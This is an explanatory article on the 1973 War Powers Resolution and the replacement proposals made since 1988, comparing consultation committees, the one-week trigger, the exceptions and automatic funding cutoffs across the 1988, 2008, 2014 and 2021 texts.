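# Proposals to Replace the War Powers Resolution with Standing Consultation Committees

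## What the War Powers Resolution requires and why people want to replace it

The War Powers Resolution is a 1973 United States law that sets rules for presidents who use military force without a declaration of war. The president must consult Congress before sending troops into combat, report to it within 48 hours of doing so, and withdraw the troops after 60 days (90 at most) unless Congress has approved the action. Congress passed the law over President Richard Nixon's veto, and presidents of both parties have disputed it ever since. Many members of Congress think it has failed, and since 1988 lawmakers and an independent commission have drafted replacements. Some would create a small standing committee of congressional leaders whom the president must consult, while others would automatically cut off funding for any action that Congress has not authorized by a deadline.

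### How the Constitution divides war powers

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and to raise and fund the armed forces, and it makes the president their commander in chief. Most people on both sides of the war powers debate accept that the president may repel an attack on the United States without waiting for Congress to vote. The Congressional Research Service report *The War Powers Resolution* describes a long dispute over whether the president may also send forces to fight abroad without asking Congress.

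Former Secretary of State Warren Christopher laid out both readings at a hearing published as the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *The Role for Congress and the President in War* (2009). Advocates of Congress argue that the framers deliberately denied the executive the English king's power to start wars. Advocates of the presidency answer that the framers wanted the official with the most information and the greatest ability to act to hold that power, and they point to what presidents have done. Former Secretary of State James Baker told the same hearing that the country had sent troops abroad 264 times and declared war five times. The count somewhat understates the role of Congress, which has also approved wars by ordinary statute, as it did against Iraq in 1991 and 2002.

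Judges have mostly declined to settle disputes between Congress and the president over the 1973 law. In 1982 a federal judge dismissed a suit in which 29 members of Congress challenged the dispatch of military advisers to El Salvador. She ruled that Congress, not a court, had to decide whether the advisers faced hostilities. According to the Congressional Research Service, another 29 members had asked to join the case to argue that Congress had ample opportunity to vote to end the mission.

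### The 1973 law, step by step

Congress wrote the War Powers Resolution in the last years of the Vietnam War. Presidents had justified that war by citing the Tonkin Gulf Resolution of 1964, a broadly worded measure that many members came to regret. In the new law's opening section, Congress stated that the president may send forces into hostilities only under a declaration of war, under a specific statute, or in an emergency created by an attack on the country or its forces. The executive branch has never accepted that this list is complete, and claims authority to act for other purposes, including rescuing citizens abroad and protecting embassies.

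The War Powers Resolution, as codified in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, first requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before introducing forces into hostilities or situations where hostilities are clearly imminent, and to keep consulting until the forces are out. According to the House committee that drafted the clause, consultation meant that the president had to ask members for advice while the decision was still open, take part in person, and share all relevant information. Merely informing members would not count. The statute doesn't include this definition and sets no consequence for a president who fails to consult.

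Next comes the report. Within 48 hours the president must write to the Speaker of the House and to the president pro tempore, the senator who formally presides when the vice president is absent. Three situations call for a report:

- forces enter hostilities, or a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent;
- forces equipped for combat enter a foreign country's territory, airspace or waters, other than for supply, repair or training;
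- new arrivals substantially enlarge a combat-equipped force already in a foreign country.

Each report must give the reasons for the deployment, the legal authority for it, and its expected scope and duration. Only the first situation starts the 60-day clock, which has caused a good deal of trouble since. The law also does not define "hostilities." The House committee meant the word to cover both actual shooting and any confrontation with a clear and present danger of armed conflict, but that explanation, too, appears only in the committee's report.

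The 60-day clock starts on the day the president submits the report or the day it is due, whichever is earlier. Under the text of the law, then, a president cannot delay the deadline by failing to file. After 60 days, the president must end the use of force unless Congress has declared war, specifically authorized the action, extended the period by law, or cannot physically meet because of an attack on the United States. The president can add up to 30 days for withdrawing the troops by certifying in writing that their safety requires it.

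Under a later clause, the War Powers Resolution gives the president no authority he did not already have. On the interpretation in the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025), the 60 days seem to serve mainly to give Congress time to approve an action that nobody has yet authorized. People still often describe the law as giving the president a free 60 or 90 days, and Representative Ron Paul told the 2009 hearing that it had "legalized war for 90 days". In practice Paul has a point, because no provision compels a president to stop sooner unless Congress acts.

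The War Powers Resolution also allowed Congress to pass a concurrent resolution at any time ordering the president to remove forces that were fighting abroad without authorization.

### Chadha and the veto

By choosing a concurrent resolution, Congress gave itself a way to end a war by simple majorities in both chambers, without the risk of a veto. A concurrent resolution does not make law and does not go to the president. A joint resolution does go to the president, and if the president vetoes it, it becomes law only if Congress overrides the veto.

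In 1983 the Supreme Court cast doubt on the War Powers Resolution's removal clause, which lets Congress use a concurrent resolution to direct the president to withdraw forces. *INS v. Chadha* concerned an immigration statute that let one chamber of Congress overturn an executive decision. The Court held that Congress can change legal rights and duties only if both chambers pass a measure and present it to the president. Two weeks later it affirmed a ruling against a different statute, which relied on a resolution of both chambers. The removal clause also relies on a resolution that both chambers pass but do not present to the president. No court has ruled on the clause, and some scholars think *Chadha* does not apply to it, but the conventional view is that a concurrent resolution cannot oblige a president to withdraw forces. When the House passed one on Somalia in 1993, its sponsor and the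 Speaker both treated it as non-binding.

Congress addressed this problem the same year by creating a fast-track procedure for a joint resolution of withdrawal. A joint resolution binds the president, but the president can veto it, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto. In 2019, both chambers passed a joint resolution to end American involvement in the war in Yemen, but President Trump vetoed it and its supporters could not override him.

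The national security lawyer Scott R. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, argues that people dismiss such defeats too quickly. Presidents defend their power to act alone partly by claiming that Congress has long accepted it, and a recorded majority against a war undermines that claim. Such a vote may also make judges more willing to hear a case. These effects are real, but neither ensures that troops come home by a given date.

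"Fast track" rules, or expedited procedures, force a measure out of committee and limit debate so that it can reach a vote. Without them, the Speaker can keep a withdrawal measure off the House floor, and opponents in the Senate can talk until 60 senators vote to stop them. Under the 1983 rules, the Senate committee has ten days to act on a joint resolution. After that, any senator who supports it can move to take it away from the committee, and debate on the measure itself is limited to ten hours. Each stage requires only a simple majority. The House has no equivalent for joint resolutions, so its members keep introducing concurrent resolutions, which still get expedited treatment there under the 1973 law but are probably not binding.

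The 1973 law also sets a timetable for measures that approve a war. Members must introduce the measure within the first 30 days of the 60-day clock, and each chamber then has deadlines for committee work and three days for a floor vote. According to the Congressional Research Service's *War Powers Resolution* (2025), Congress has never fully used this timetable because it has usually moved faster by other means.

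Every proposal has to settle what happens to a military action if Congress does nothing. Under a default to stop, the action must end unless Congress approves it, while under a default to continue, it may go on unless Congress forbids it. The 1973 law in effect uses both in turn. If Congress does nothing, the action may continue for 60 days and then must end. Representative Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, the senior Republican at the 2009 hearing, pressed the witnesses on this point because the 2008 draft statute that Baker and Christopher had come to defend lets the action continue.

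### Three complaints

Critics complain that the law requires the president to consult "Congress", a body of 535 people, without specifying which members. The House version had specified the leadership and the appropriate committees, but negotiators from the two chambers removed those words to allow more flexibility. Presidents have used this flexibility. In 1975, after Cambodian patrol boats seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*, President Ford ordered its recapture. His administration held that it had consulted Congress by notifying congressional leaders before the operation began, but most of Congress thought consultation meant asking for their views before he decided. In 1980 President Carter told nobody in Congress that his attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran was under way because, he said, it depended on total surprise.

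Lee Hamilton, a former chairman of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, told the committee that Congress is "a very large, very diffuse institution" and hard for a president to consult. Christopher said that when presidents do consult, they naturally tend to call the members they think will agree with them.

The second complaint is that presidents' reports to Congress rarely cite the clause that starts the clock. Presidents sent 168 reports under the law between 1975 and March 2017. Only one, on the *Mayaguez*, cited that clause, and by then the fighting was over. Presidents usually describe a report as "consistent with" the War Powers Resolution without specifying which of the three situations it covers. Congress can specify the situation itself, and did so once, when it passed a law setting the start of hostilities in Lebanon at August 29, 1983.

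Presidents of both parties have found other ways around the 60-day clock, as *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) describes. The Obama administration argued that limited, low-risk air operations over Libya were not hostilities. The Biden administration treated successive strikes on militias in Iraq and Syria as separate episodes, each with its own clock. The Trump administration appears to have taken a similar line on Iran, according to Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*. In 2023, Congress added a duty to report any incident in which American forces are involved in an attack, but such a report does not start the clock.

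The third complaint, which underlies this avoidance, comes from presidents. They deny that congressional silence can end a war. Nixon objected in his veto message that the deadline would cut off presidential powers without Congress having to do anything. Later officials asked how Congress could end an independent constitutional power "by the mere passage of time". They also raised practical objections, chiefly that a public deadline lets an enemy know how long to hold out and puts troops at greater risk. In 2009 Baker likewise faulted the law for purporting to let Congress "halt military campaigns simply by inaction", and he gave this as the reason no president files the report in a way that would start the clock.

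The legal part of this objection is weaker than its long history suggests. The law's drafters would reply that the 60-day limit takes nothing away from a president who had no authority to use force in the first place. Anderson notes that executive branch lawyers have grown more sceptical of Nixon's argument since 1973, even though President Trump revived it in 2026. But as long as the courts decline to rule on the limit, its effect depends on whether presidents believe it binds them, and they mostly treat it as something to manage.

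### Is the law the problem?

Some members of Congress oppose replacing the resolution. "I do not think we need a change in the law," Representative Dana Rohrabacher told Baker and Christopher. He said Congress already had the powers it needed but had been too "gutless" to use them. He cited the 1999 air war against Yugoslavia. The House failed to authorize the war in a 213 to 213 tie, rejected both a declaration of war and a withdrawal, and joined the Senate in funding the campaign.

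Colleagues in both parties partly agreed. Gerald Connolly said Congress needed to meet its responsibility, and Bill Delahunt blamed its habit of avoiding the burden of authorizing war. But Delahunt planned a bill of his own, while Paul wanted to repeal the law and put nothing in its place. Opponents of the law had made a similar argument in 1973, the year Congress enacted it. They said Congress could already forbid a war or refuse to fund it, and warned that the new law would be ineffective without a clear will to act.

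The House has used its control over its own rules to switch off the expedited procedures for particular measures, and since 2025 it has not counted days it designates as "district work periods" toward the deadlines for concurrent resolutions. Polarization has also left lawmakers far less willing to challenge a president of their own party, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *How Congress Can Still Influence Trump's Iran War*.

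Yet lack of will cannot be the whole explanation. In 2019 majorities of both chambers voted against the war in Yemen, but a veto blocked them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress Declines to Demand a Say in the Iran War* (2026), nearly half of all members voted in March 2026 to make the president seek authorization. They were outvoted, but a wish to avoid responsibility does not explain their votes well. Anderson thinks the existing clock still has some effect, because presidents adjust the pace and scope of their operations so that they can claim to comply with it.

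Rohrabacher's argument is strongest against any reform that depends on Congress to confront a president. It is weaker against rules that change who is consulted beforehand or how many votes it takes to stop military action. Governments will face the same questions over urgent decisions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Officials may also have to make those decisions before a legislature can vote, so someone has to settle in advance whom they must consult and whether silence counts as approval.

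## The replacement proposals since 1988 and what became of them

Congress has not enacted any of the proposed replacements for the War Powers Resolution. The proposals were based on two different theories of what had gone wrong. The earlier bills followed the theory that the president and Congress would make better decisions about war if the law required them to consult first, without having to settle which of them has the last word. The other theory was that Congress has the last word, and that a president who acts without its approval should lose funding for the action.

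### Consultation groups, 1986 to 1988

On April 14, 1986, President Ronald Reagan called congressional leaders to the White House at 4 p.m. and told them that American warplanes had taken off two hours earlier to bomb Libya. Senator Richard Lugar, who attended, described the meeting at a 2009 hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *War Powers in the 21st Century* (2010). They talked for two and a half hours, with the strike due at about 7 p.m. Lugar considered this acceptable consultation because the planes could have turned around if the leaders had strongly objected. Some commentators thought it fell well short of what the 1973 law required.

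A measure to establish a consultation group in Congress, S.J. Res. 340, came before the Senate less than four weeks after the raid, on May 8 according to the index entry in the Congressional Record's *War Powers Act*. It did not become law, but lawmakers in both chambers took up the idea again in 1988.

During the Iran-Iraq War, Reagan ordered American warships to protect Kuwaiti oil tankers sailing under the American flag. Howard Berman, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in 2009, recalled that members could never get the administration to admit that the warships had entered hostilities. Berman worked with Dante Fascell and Lee Hamilton on H.J. Res. 675, which would have required the president to consult a permanent group of congressional leaders and members chosen by their parties. They reasoned that if the law named the group in advance, an administration could no longer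 maintain that consultation was unnecessary or unwise. The measure also invited the president to seek approval before acting.

The Senate's version, S.J. Res. 323, had more influential sponsors. Majority leader Robert Byrd, Armed Services Committee chairman Sam Nunn, the committee's senior Republican John Warner, and George Mitchell introduced it on May 19, 1988. The CIA's *New War Powers Act* (1988) reproduces its opening page, which describes it as a set of amendments to the 1973 law, so it would have rewritten the law without repealing it.

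Byrd said in the Los Angeles Times' *Senators Aim to Alter War Powers Act* that presidents had not consulted Congress adequately before moving toward hostilities, and that he expected the new group to change that. He also agreed with the executive branch that the 60-day limit helps adversaries. Nunn made the same objection in the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Leaders Move to Amend War Powers Act*: "It means the jerks can jerk us around." Byrd added that the law had no consequences for a president who ignored it.

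The four senators therefore offered presidents a trade. They would drop the automatic withdrawal after 60 days, and troops could stay unless Congress voted to recall them. In return, the leadership group could invoke the law if a president refused to report. It could then introduce a resolution to authorize the deployment or end it, and opponents could not delay that resolution in either chamber.

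This proposal was a sensible answer to presidents who worded their reports to avoid starting the 60-day clock, because congressional leaders would no longer have to wait for a report that started it. But presidents stood to gain more from the trade than Congress did, since they could veto a measure to recall troops.

The Los Angeles Times reported that the measure had a good chance of passing the Senate that year but an uncertain one in the House. The White House did not comment on the details but repeated that it considered the existing law unconstitutional. A special subcommittee then held nine days of hearings on war powers between July and September. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee published the record in 1989 as *The War Power After 200 Years: Congress and the President at a Constitutional Impasse*. Congress passed neither the Senate measure nor the House one.

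Proposals continued through the 1990s. In 1995 the House voted 217 to 201 against an amendment to repeal the central provisions of the 1973 law. The Congressional Research Service's history of the law's first 28 years listed most of the choices that a drafter still faces, including a different time limit, a new rule in place of automatic withdrawal, a funding cutoff and a consultation group. It listed the funding cutoff and the consultation group as separate amendments, and drafters have kept them separate since.

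### A commission that declined to take sides

In February 2007 the Miller Center, a public affairs institute at the University of Virginia, set up the National War Powers Commission, which it called a "private bipartisan panel" (Miller Center, 2007). Democrats had just taken control of Congress and were trying to limit troop numbers in Iraq and set a timetable for withdrawal. They lacked the votes to override a veto, and the White House argued that such limits would violate the Constitution (The Washington Times, 2008).

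James Baker and Warren Christopher led the 12-member commission, which was half Democrats and half Republicans. Its members included Abner Mikva, a former judge and Democratic congressman, and Edwin Meese, Reagan's former attorney general. According to the University of Virginia (2008), the members met seven times over 13 months and interviewed more than 40 witnesses. Their report was unanimous.

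On July 8, 2008, the National War Powers Commission (2008) recommended that Congress repeal the 1973 law and replace it with the War Powers Consultation Act of 2009. The commission dated the draft 2009 because it wanted the next president and Congress to enact it within the new administration's first 100 days. Neither party yet knew who that president would be, so it was a reasonable time to ask both to accept a neutral rule.

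Christopher told the Senate committee that the commission's members wrote a statute because lawmakers would find it more useful than recommendations alone, which are all that many commissions issue. He invited senators to improve it.

The National War Powers Commission believed that most earlier proposals had failed because each adopted one side's reading of the Constitution and dismissed the other's. Nearly all of them, however, had called for the president and Congress to consult before going to war, and polls going back decades showed that the public wanted this too. The commission therefore kept the call for consultation but took no side in the constitutional dispute, stating in its draft that the act was not meant to "define, circumscribe, or enhance" either branch's constitutional war powers. The draft also gave the courts no explicit role, mainly to avoid constitutional objections.

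Representative Bill Delahunt believed that a president needs authorization from Congress even after sincere consultation between the two. "We punt on it, if you would," Hamilton, by then a member of the commission, told him. Hamilton said Delahunt could vote for the draft and continue to argue his position.

The commissioners did not expect consultation to stop many wars. Hamilton told senators that Congress would support the president in almost every case he could imagine. He wanted its leaders to hear the president's plans and give their own views early, and every member to vote afterward. This would give the country broader support when it went to war. The draft's sanctions were therefore political. Representative Dan Burton said that public opinion was the only real "teeth" in the proposal, and Baker agreed.

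### Hamilton's test

Hamilton also explained why the commission insisted on balance. He told the House committee that if members of Congress saw the bill as tilting constitutional power toward either branch, "the bill is dead. It will never pass." Baker replied that such a bill might pass but would not become law, and Hamilton agreed.

The votes needed to pass a replacement support Baker's position on the correction. A bill that clearly strengthens Congress needs either the signature of the president it would restrain or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Congress overrode a veto to enact the War Powers Resolution in 1973 but has not done so for any replacement. Congress would also have to pass any bill that clearly strengthens the president, even though it would lose power as a result.

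Many critics thought the commission's own draft failed the test. Roll Call's *War Powers Proposal Gives the President Even More Authority* (2008) made the charge within days of the announcement. Louis Fisher, a war powers specialist at the Library of Congress, developed it at length in *The Baker-Christopher War Powers Commission*. He argued that the report promised equal respect to both branches but made it easier for a president to start a war and greatly weakened congressional and public control. Ron Paul and Senator Russell Feingold both objected that if a president could continue a war unless Congress forbade it, support from just over a third of either chamber would be enough to keep it going.

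Baker answered that presidents already had this power in practice, so he did not think the draft gave them anything new. Berman had identified the disagreement at the House hearing when he asked, "Are you measuring it against what you believe or what the reality is?"

The draft guaranteed Congress consultation and a vote, neither of which it had in practice, but gave up the rule in the 1973 law as written that an unapproved war must end. The commission's own summary listed the reversal of that rule among the draft's attractions for a president. Fisher and Feingold therefore had good grounds for denying that the draft was neutral. It took no position on who holds the war power under the Constitution, but a statute has to establish whether a war may continue if Congress does nothing, and either rule favours either Congress or the president.

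Feingold also worried, as did Berman, that a future president might meet with the consultation committee, declare the duty to consult fulfilled, and skip the kind of advance vote that presidents had sought from Congress before both wars with Iraq. Baker thought consultation would make presidents more likely to seek a vote, since they want the political support that approval brings. Neither side had direct evidence, because no president had ever worked with such a committee.

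### What happened to the 2008 draft

The draft was well received in 2009. Berman was not sure that it struck the right balance between the branches but called it a real improvement on existing law. John Kerry, who chaired the Senate committee, thought it threaded the needle "very skillfully" because it left the president free to act in an emergency but made Congress take a position. The House committee held its hearing in March and the Senate committee in April, but Congress then left the 1973 law unchanged.

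The Senate hearing suggests some reasons. Several senators worried about the new committee's permanent staff. Bob Corker said the existing committees on foreign relations, the armed services and intelligence could become even less relevant. Baker pointed out that under the draft, the two foreign affairs committees would still handle resolutions on a war. Even so, the commission was asking the Foreign Relations Committee to approve a body that some of its members saw as a rival.

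Timing may also have mattered. Kerry argued that Congress should settle the rules while public attention was elsewhere, because it would be least able to change anything during a crisis. That is a good argument for careful drafting, but few voters would notice at such a time if Congress did nothing.

### The 2014 bill

John McCain was running for president when the commission reported, and his campaign called its proposal "an interesting approach". Six years later, on January 16, 2014, he joined Senators Tim Kaine and Angus King in introducing the War Powers Consultation Act of 2014. The bill built on the commission's recommendations, as the University of Virginia's *Miller Center Report Forms Basis for New War Powers Act* reported, and repeated the promise not to define either branch's constitutional powers. Representative Frank Wolf introduced the companion bill, H.R. 5416, in the House.

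In a Senate speech in July 2013, almost exactly 40 years after the Senate passed the War Powers Resolution, Senator Tim Kaine began an effort to replace it. Kaine (2014), in *U.S. Senator Tim Kaine Introduces War Powers Consultation Act of 2014*, dated the law to the closing phase of the Vietnam War and proposed repealing it.

Fisher, by then at the Constitution Project, a legal research and advocacy group, objected again. He wrote that the decision to go to war "demands full debate within the Congress and ..." In *On war powers, the case for a consistent process*, Kaine agreed but rejected what he saw as Fisher's assumption that existing practice produces such a debate. He wrote that history showed no consistent procedure requiring one. Baker had made the same argument from practice, and it has the same difficulty here. Kaine could show that the 1973 law had not secured a full debate, but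 a critic could still prefer to strengthen its deadline rather than give it up.

The Senate sent the bill to the Foreign Relations Committee on the day it was introduced. Later that year, as politicians discussed whether to authorize further force in Iraq, Lawfare's *Fence-Sitting and War Powers Reforms* noted that not much seemed to have come of it. LegiScan's *US SB1939* (2014) records that it died in committee. The House companion went to the Foreign Affairs and Rules committees and did not become law either.

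This outcome counts against the commission's diagnosis. If earlier proposals had failed only because they took sides, a bill with sponsors from both parties and an express promise of neutrality should have got further. Opponents may not have believed the promise, or many members may not have wanted to cast the vote the bill required. Hamilton had warned senators of this reluctance in 2009, joking that he could imagine some House members, though surely no senators, who would not want to vote.

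### Approval first

Delahunt told the commissioners in 2009 that he and Walter Jones, a Republican, would introduce a bill that embraced consultation but gave Congress a different role. He thought Congress had to approve a war before it began and couldn't rely on withholding money afterward. The 2021 bill starts from the same premise.

Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders introduced the National Security Powers Act on July 20, 2021. They had also led the 2019 effort to end U.S. military involvement in Yemen, and learned from President Trump's veto how little a majority in Congress can do when a president may continue military action unless Congress stops it.

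According to *Sanders, Murphy, Lee Introduce Sweeping, Bipartisan Legislation To Overhaul Congress’ Role*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, their bill requires the president to consult congressional leaders and obtain authorization before using the powers it covers. Funding for anything unauthorized ends automatically after a set number of days. The sponsors applied the same approach to large arms sales and declarations of national emergency because, in their view, Congress had over the years let presidents act first in all three areas and now needed two-thirds of each chamber to stop them.

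In September 2021, Representatives Jim McGovern, a Democrat, and Peter Meijer, a Republican, introduced a House counterpart, the National Security Reforms and Accountability Act. A fact sheet from McGovern's office says the bill "flips the script", since a president who wants to continue fighting would have to win a vote. The bill shortens the 60-day limit to 20 days. Its text is close to the Senate bill's, but it adds provisions on international law, for example, and handles votes on arms sales differently.

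Neither bill advanced. Bill Sponsor's *National Security Powers Act of 2021* (2021) lists the Senate bill's introduction as its latest action. The House bill attracted 16 cosponsors, 14 of them Democrats, according to ProPublica's *National Security Reforms and Accountability Act* (2021). Its last recorded step was a referral to a subcommittee on economic development, public buildings and emergency management, which has little to do with war. LegiScan's *US HB5410* (2021) records that it died in committee. By joining three reforms in one bill, the sponsors made a coherent argument about presidential power, but they also allowed more committees to stall the bill by not acting on it.

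McGovern tried again on July 27, 2023, this time with Nancy Mace as his Republican partner (Responsible Statecraft, *Bipartisan effort to claw back war powers from White House launched today*, 2023). Congress did not enact that version either.

The 2021 bill openly tilts power toward Congress, so Hamilton would have predicted its failure. It died in committee, but so did the 2014 bill, which was written to pass his test. Their records therefore cannot show which bill would have come closer to a majority.

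### How the designs compare

The table compares the main proposals with the law they were meant to replace. A "significant armed conflict" is, roughly, combat that lasts or is likely to last more than a week.

| | Trigger | Body consulted | Deadline | Default if Congress does nothing | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 law | Hostilities, undefined | "Congress", with no members named | 60 days, up to 90 | Stop at the deadline | No automatic cutoff |
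| 1988 Senate measure | Hostilities | Permanent group of congressional leaders | None for withdrawal | Continue | No automatic cutoff |
| 2008 draft | Significant armed conflict | Joint Congressional Consultation Committee | 30 days for a resolution of approval | Continue | No automatic cutoff |
| 2014 bill | Significant armed conflict | Joint Congressional Consultation Committee | 30 days for a resolution of approval | Continue | No automatic cutoff |
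| 2021 bill | Hostilities, broadly defined | Congressional leaders, with no standing committee | 20 days | Stop at the deadline | Automatic cutoff |

None of the three main texts (the 2008 draft, the 2014 bill and the Senate's 2021 bill) combines a standing consultation committee with an automatic funding cutoff. The House counterpart to the 2021 bill comes no closer. McGovern's fact sheet on it describes a duty to consult congressional leaders and an automatic cutoff, but no permanent committee.

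A drafter could put both features in one bill, but they have stayed separate because their supporters wanted different things. The committees' designers wanted a law that presidents would accept, and presidents have objected to automatic deadlines since Nixon. The cutoff's sponsors wanted Congress as a whole to decide, and a small committee adds little to that aim. Presidents would probably resist a combined bill because of the funding cutoff, and ordinary members would probably resist it because of the committee.

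### After the November 2026 elections

Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. The senators most likely to do so were not up for election in 2026. Kaine, King, Murphy and Sanders won their current six-year terms in 2024, and Lee won his in 2022.

The elections also did not remove the main obstacle, which is that President Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, can veto any replacement law. The measures on Iran that came to a vote in March 2026 failed to win even a simple majority. They concerned only one war and would not have changed the 1973 law.

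The House adopts its rules every two years, without needing the Senate's approval or the president's signature. In January 2027, the new House could stop suspending the fast-track rules for war powers measures, or count every calendar day toward their deadlines. However, it cannot use its rules to require a president to consult anyone.

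## Deciding which military actions the law covers

The drafter of a war powers law must first choose its trigger, the kind of military action that imposes duties on the president. If an action falls outside the definition, the president need not consult anyone about it and Congress need not vote on it. The 1973 law used "hostilities" as its trigger but did not define it. The 2008 draft and the 2014 bill replaced the word with a test based mainly on how long the fighting lasts. The 2021 bill kept "hostilities" and defined it so broadly that almost any use of lethal force would count.

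### The one-week test

The definition in the U.S. Senate's *War Powers Consultation Act of 2014* (2014) closely follows the commission's. A significant armed conflict is any conflict that Congress has expressly authorized, or any combat operation that lasts more than a week or that the president expects to last more than a week. Seven kinds of action do not count:

- actions to repel attacks, or prevent imminent attacks, on the United States, its territories, embassies, consulates or forces abroad;
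- limited reprisals against terrorists or states that sponsor terrorism;
- humanitarian missions after natural disasters;
- investigations, or acts to prevent criminal activity, abroad;
- covert operations;
- training exercises;
- missions to protect or rescue American citizens, or military or diplomatic personnel, abroad.

The 2008 draft has the same seven exceptions, which Fisher quotes in full. The National War Powers Commission "strongly encouraged" presidents to consult in advance on these lesser actions but did not require it.

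Hamilton told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that the commission had struggled to define which military actions the law should cover and had settled on how long they last. Duration is easy to measure, and a president could not escape the test by arguing, as the Obama administration did over Libya, that a months-long air campaign posed little risk to American forces. The test also leaves out minor incidents. At the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, Lugar cited a recent rescue operation against Somali pirates and asked whether every order that might lead to some use of force should require consultation.

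But the length of a military action is a poor measure of its importance. Kerry asked whether the definition depended on an operation's length or on its size and scope, and Baker said it was mostly length. By the end of the hearing, Kerry suggested that the invasion of a country might need separate treatment. The test is also least certain just before an operation begins, when consultation would be most useful. The only guide then is the president's own estimate of how long the fighting will last, and Baker conceded that "you can't always get inside a President's head."

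### The rule that the 2014 bill left out

To prevent abuse of the exceptions, section 4(B) of the 2008 draft removes the exemption from any action that becomes a significant armed conflict. The president must then consult, and Congress must vote. Christopher quoted this provision in a written answer to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Representative David Scott asked how it would work if a president sent forces into Pakistan to pursue terrorists on the border. Christopher replied that a raid of a day or two would be exempt, but the president would have to consult if the operation lasted longer than seven days.

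This conversion rule leaves the exceptions with very little effect. If the president expects a combat operation to end within a week and it does, it falls outside the main definition and needs no exception. One that lasts longer loses its exception after seven days. The exceptions can therefore matter only in the first week of an operation that the president expects to last longer than that, when they might excuse him from consulting beforehand.

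Few members of the House committee could have worked this out from their copies of the draft, because the committee had renumbered the sections when printing it. The definitions and exceptions appeared in section 9, but the conversion rule still referred to section 3. Ros-Lehtinen read out the exceptions and said they were not subject to the seven-day rule. Christopher directed her to section 4(b), which did not help because her copy was numbered differently. When Smith of New Jersey raised the same concern, the witnesses assured him that the exceptions ended after seven days. Christopher identified the misprint and gave the correct references later in the hearing, and Berman then summed up the rule: "Consultation trumps exceptions after 7 days."

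The 2014 bill has no such rule. Section 3 lists the seven exceptions, and no other section ends an exemption when an operation is prolonged. The main definition applies "except as provided" in the list of exceptions, so the exceptions override the one-week test. A president could therefore conduct a campaign "to prevent criminal activity abroad" for years without having to consult, compared with a week under the 2008 draft. Ros-Lehtinen's reading was wrong about the commission's draft, but it is the natural reading of the 2014 bill.

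The sponsors may not have intended this. The reference to the exceptions in section 3(a) cites a "paragraph (2)" that does not exist, and elsewhere the bill calls the new committee "the Commission". These errors suggest that someone adapted the commission's text in a hurry, but they do not prove that the omission was accidental. The U.S. House of Representatives' *War Powers Consultation Act of 2014* (2014), which Wolf introduced almost eight months later, repeats the broken reference and also lacks the conversion rule.

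The exceptions still have some limits. The one for reprisals covers only "limited" reprisals, and a year of bombing would be hard to describe that way. Each exception also depends on the mission's purpose, so a rescue that turned into an occupation would no longer qualify. The president would have to list excepted operations, other than covert ones, in a classified annual report to the consultation committee, but that report could arrive more than a year after an operation began. The bill also requires regular consultation on significant matters of national security, which the 2008 draft only encouraged. These provisions don't replace the conversion rule, because none of them forces Congress to vote, but a drafter could restore the rule in one sentence.

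### Do the exceptions swallow the rule?

Even with the conversion rule, several members of Congress thought the exceptions were too broad. Ros-Lehtinen asked whether "a creative Executive" could interpret them broadly enough to avoid the statute. Smith feared a president could fit almost anything into them, and he thought the language about imminent attacks and terrorism resembled the case for invading Iraq. He also worried a president might treat everything as secret to avoid consulting in advance.

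On reprisals, Feingold argued more narrowly that an attack on another government is an act of war, however limited it is meant to be, and could provoke a long conflict. He asked whether a president should seek approval first whenever possible. Fisher objected to the exception for reprisals because the executive branch alone would decide what counted as "limited" and as a "reprisal". He noted that the official list of state sponsors of terrorism included Iran and North Korea. He also objected to the exception for covert operations, citing the CIA's part in overthrowing Iran's prime minister in 1953, which he thought was still hurting the United States politically.

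Hamilton defended the exceptions as precise and limited, though he admitted that the commission might not have got the language "exactly right". Baker gave two different answers about covert operations. He told the House committee that the draft exempted them completely because other statutes govern them, but he told senators that it would cover them if they grew into more than seven days of continuing combat. The words of section 4(B) that Christopher quoted support the second answer. If the law did cover such an operation, a vote by the whole Congress would make it hard to keep the operation secret.

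The commissioners replied more broadly that no definition can stop a president determined to evade it. Christopher acknowledged that presidents might deliberately underestimate how long an operation would take, but said that any war powers statute must to some degree "assume the good faith of the parties involved" and that Congress has political remedies if a president acts in bad faith. Baker asked for "a modicum of good faith on both sides".

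The law must rely on some good faith, since Congress cannot anticipate every operation and the courts rarely intervene. But after decades in which presidents avoided starting the 1973 law's clock, a drafter should expect them to use any available exception. The conversion rule makes no difference for the short, violent strike that worried Feingold, but it is valuable because a president who claims an exception in bad faith can avoid the law for only a week. The 2014 bill gave up that limit.

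### Hostilities in the 2021 bill

The 2021 bill addresses the arguments that presidents had used to avoid the 1973 law. Just Security's *A Giant Step Forward for War Powers Reform* describes one of them, that "intermittent" engagements did not start the 60-day clock. The bill's text, listed by Bill Sponsor, counts any use of lethal or potentially lethal force by or against United States forces as hostilities. This applies however brief the force is, even if it is remote or intermittent, and whether it takes place on land or in cyberspace.

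Three supporting definitions extend the bill's reach:

- "United States forces" include paramilitary personnel and contractors working for any government agency, so a president could not avoid the law by giving a mission to the CIA.
- A "serious risk of hostilities" exists when American forces will more likely than not end up in hostilities, even if their main task is training.
- To "introduce" forces includes assigning them to advise, accompany, supply or train foreign troops who are fighting, if this help makes the United States a party to the conflict or probably will.

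Covert action is exempt only if the government intends its effects to be exclusively non-lethal.

Before introducing forces into hostilities or a serious risk of them, the president must send Congress a report and obtain a specific statute. The statute must define the mission, name the countries or armed groups that American forces may fight, and expire within two years. The only exception is for repelling a sudden attack on the country, its forces or its citizens overseas, or a "concrete, specific, and immediate threat" of such an attack. Even then, the president may act first only if waiting up to 72 hours for Congress to be briefed and vote would prevent an effective defense. He must inform Congress within 48 hours and, within seven days, either request authorization or certify that the forces have left and that he does not intend to send them back.

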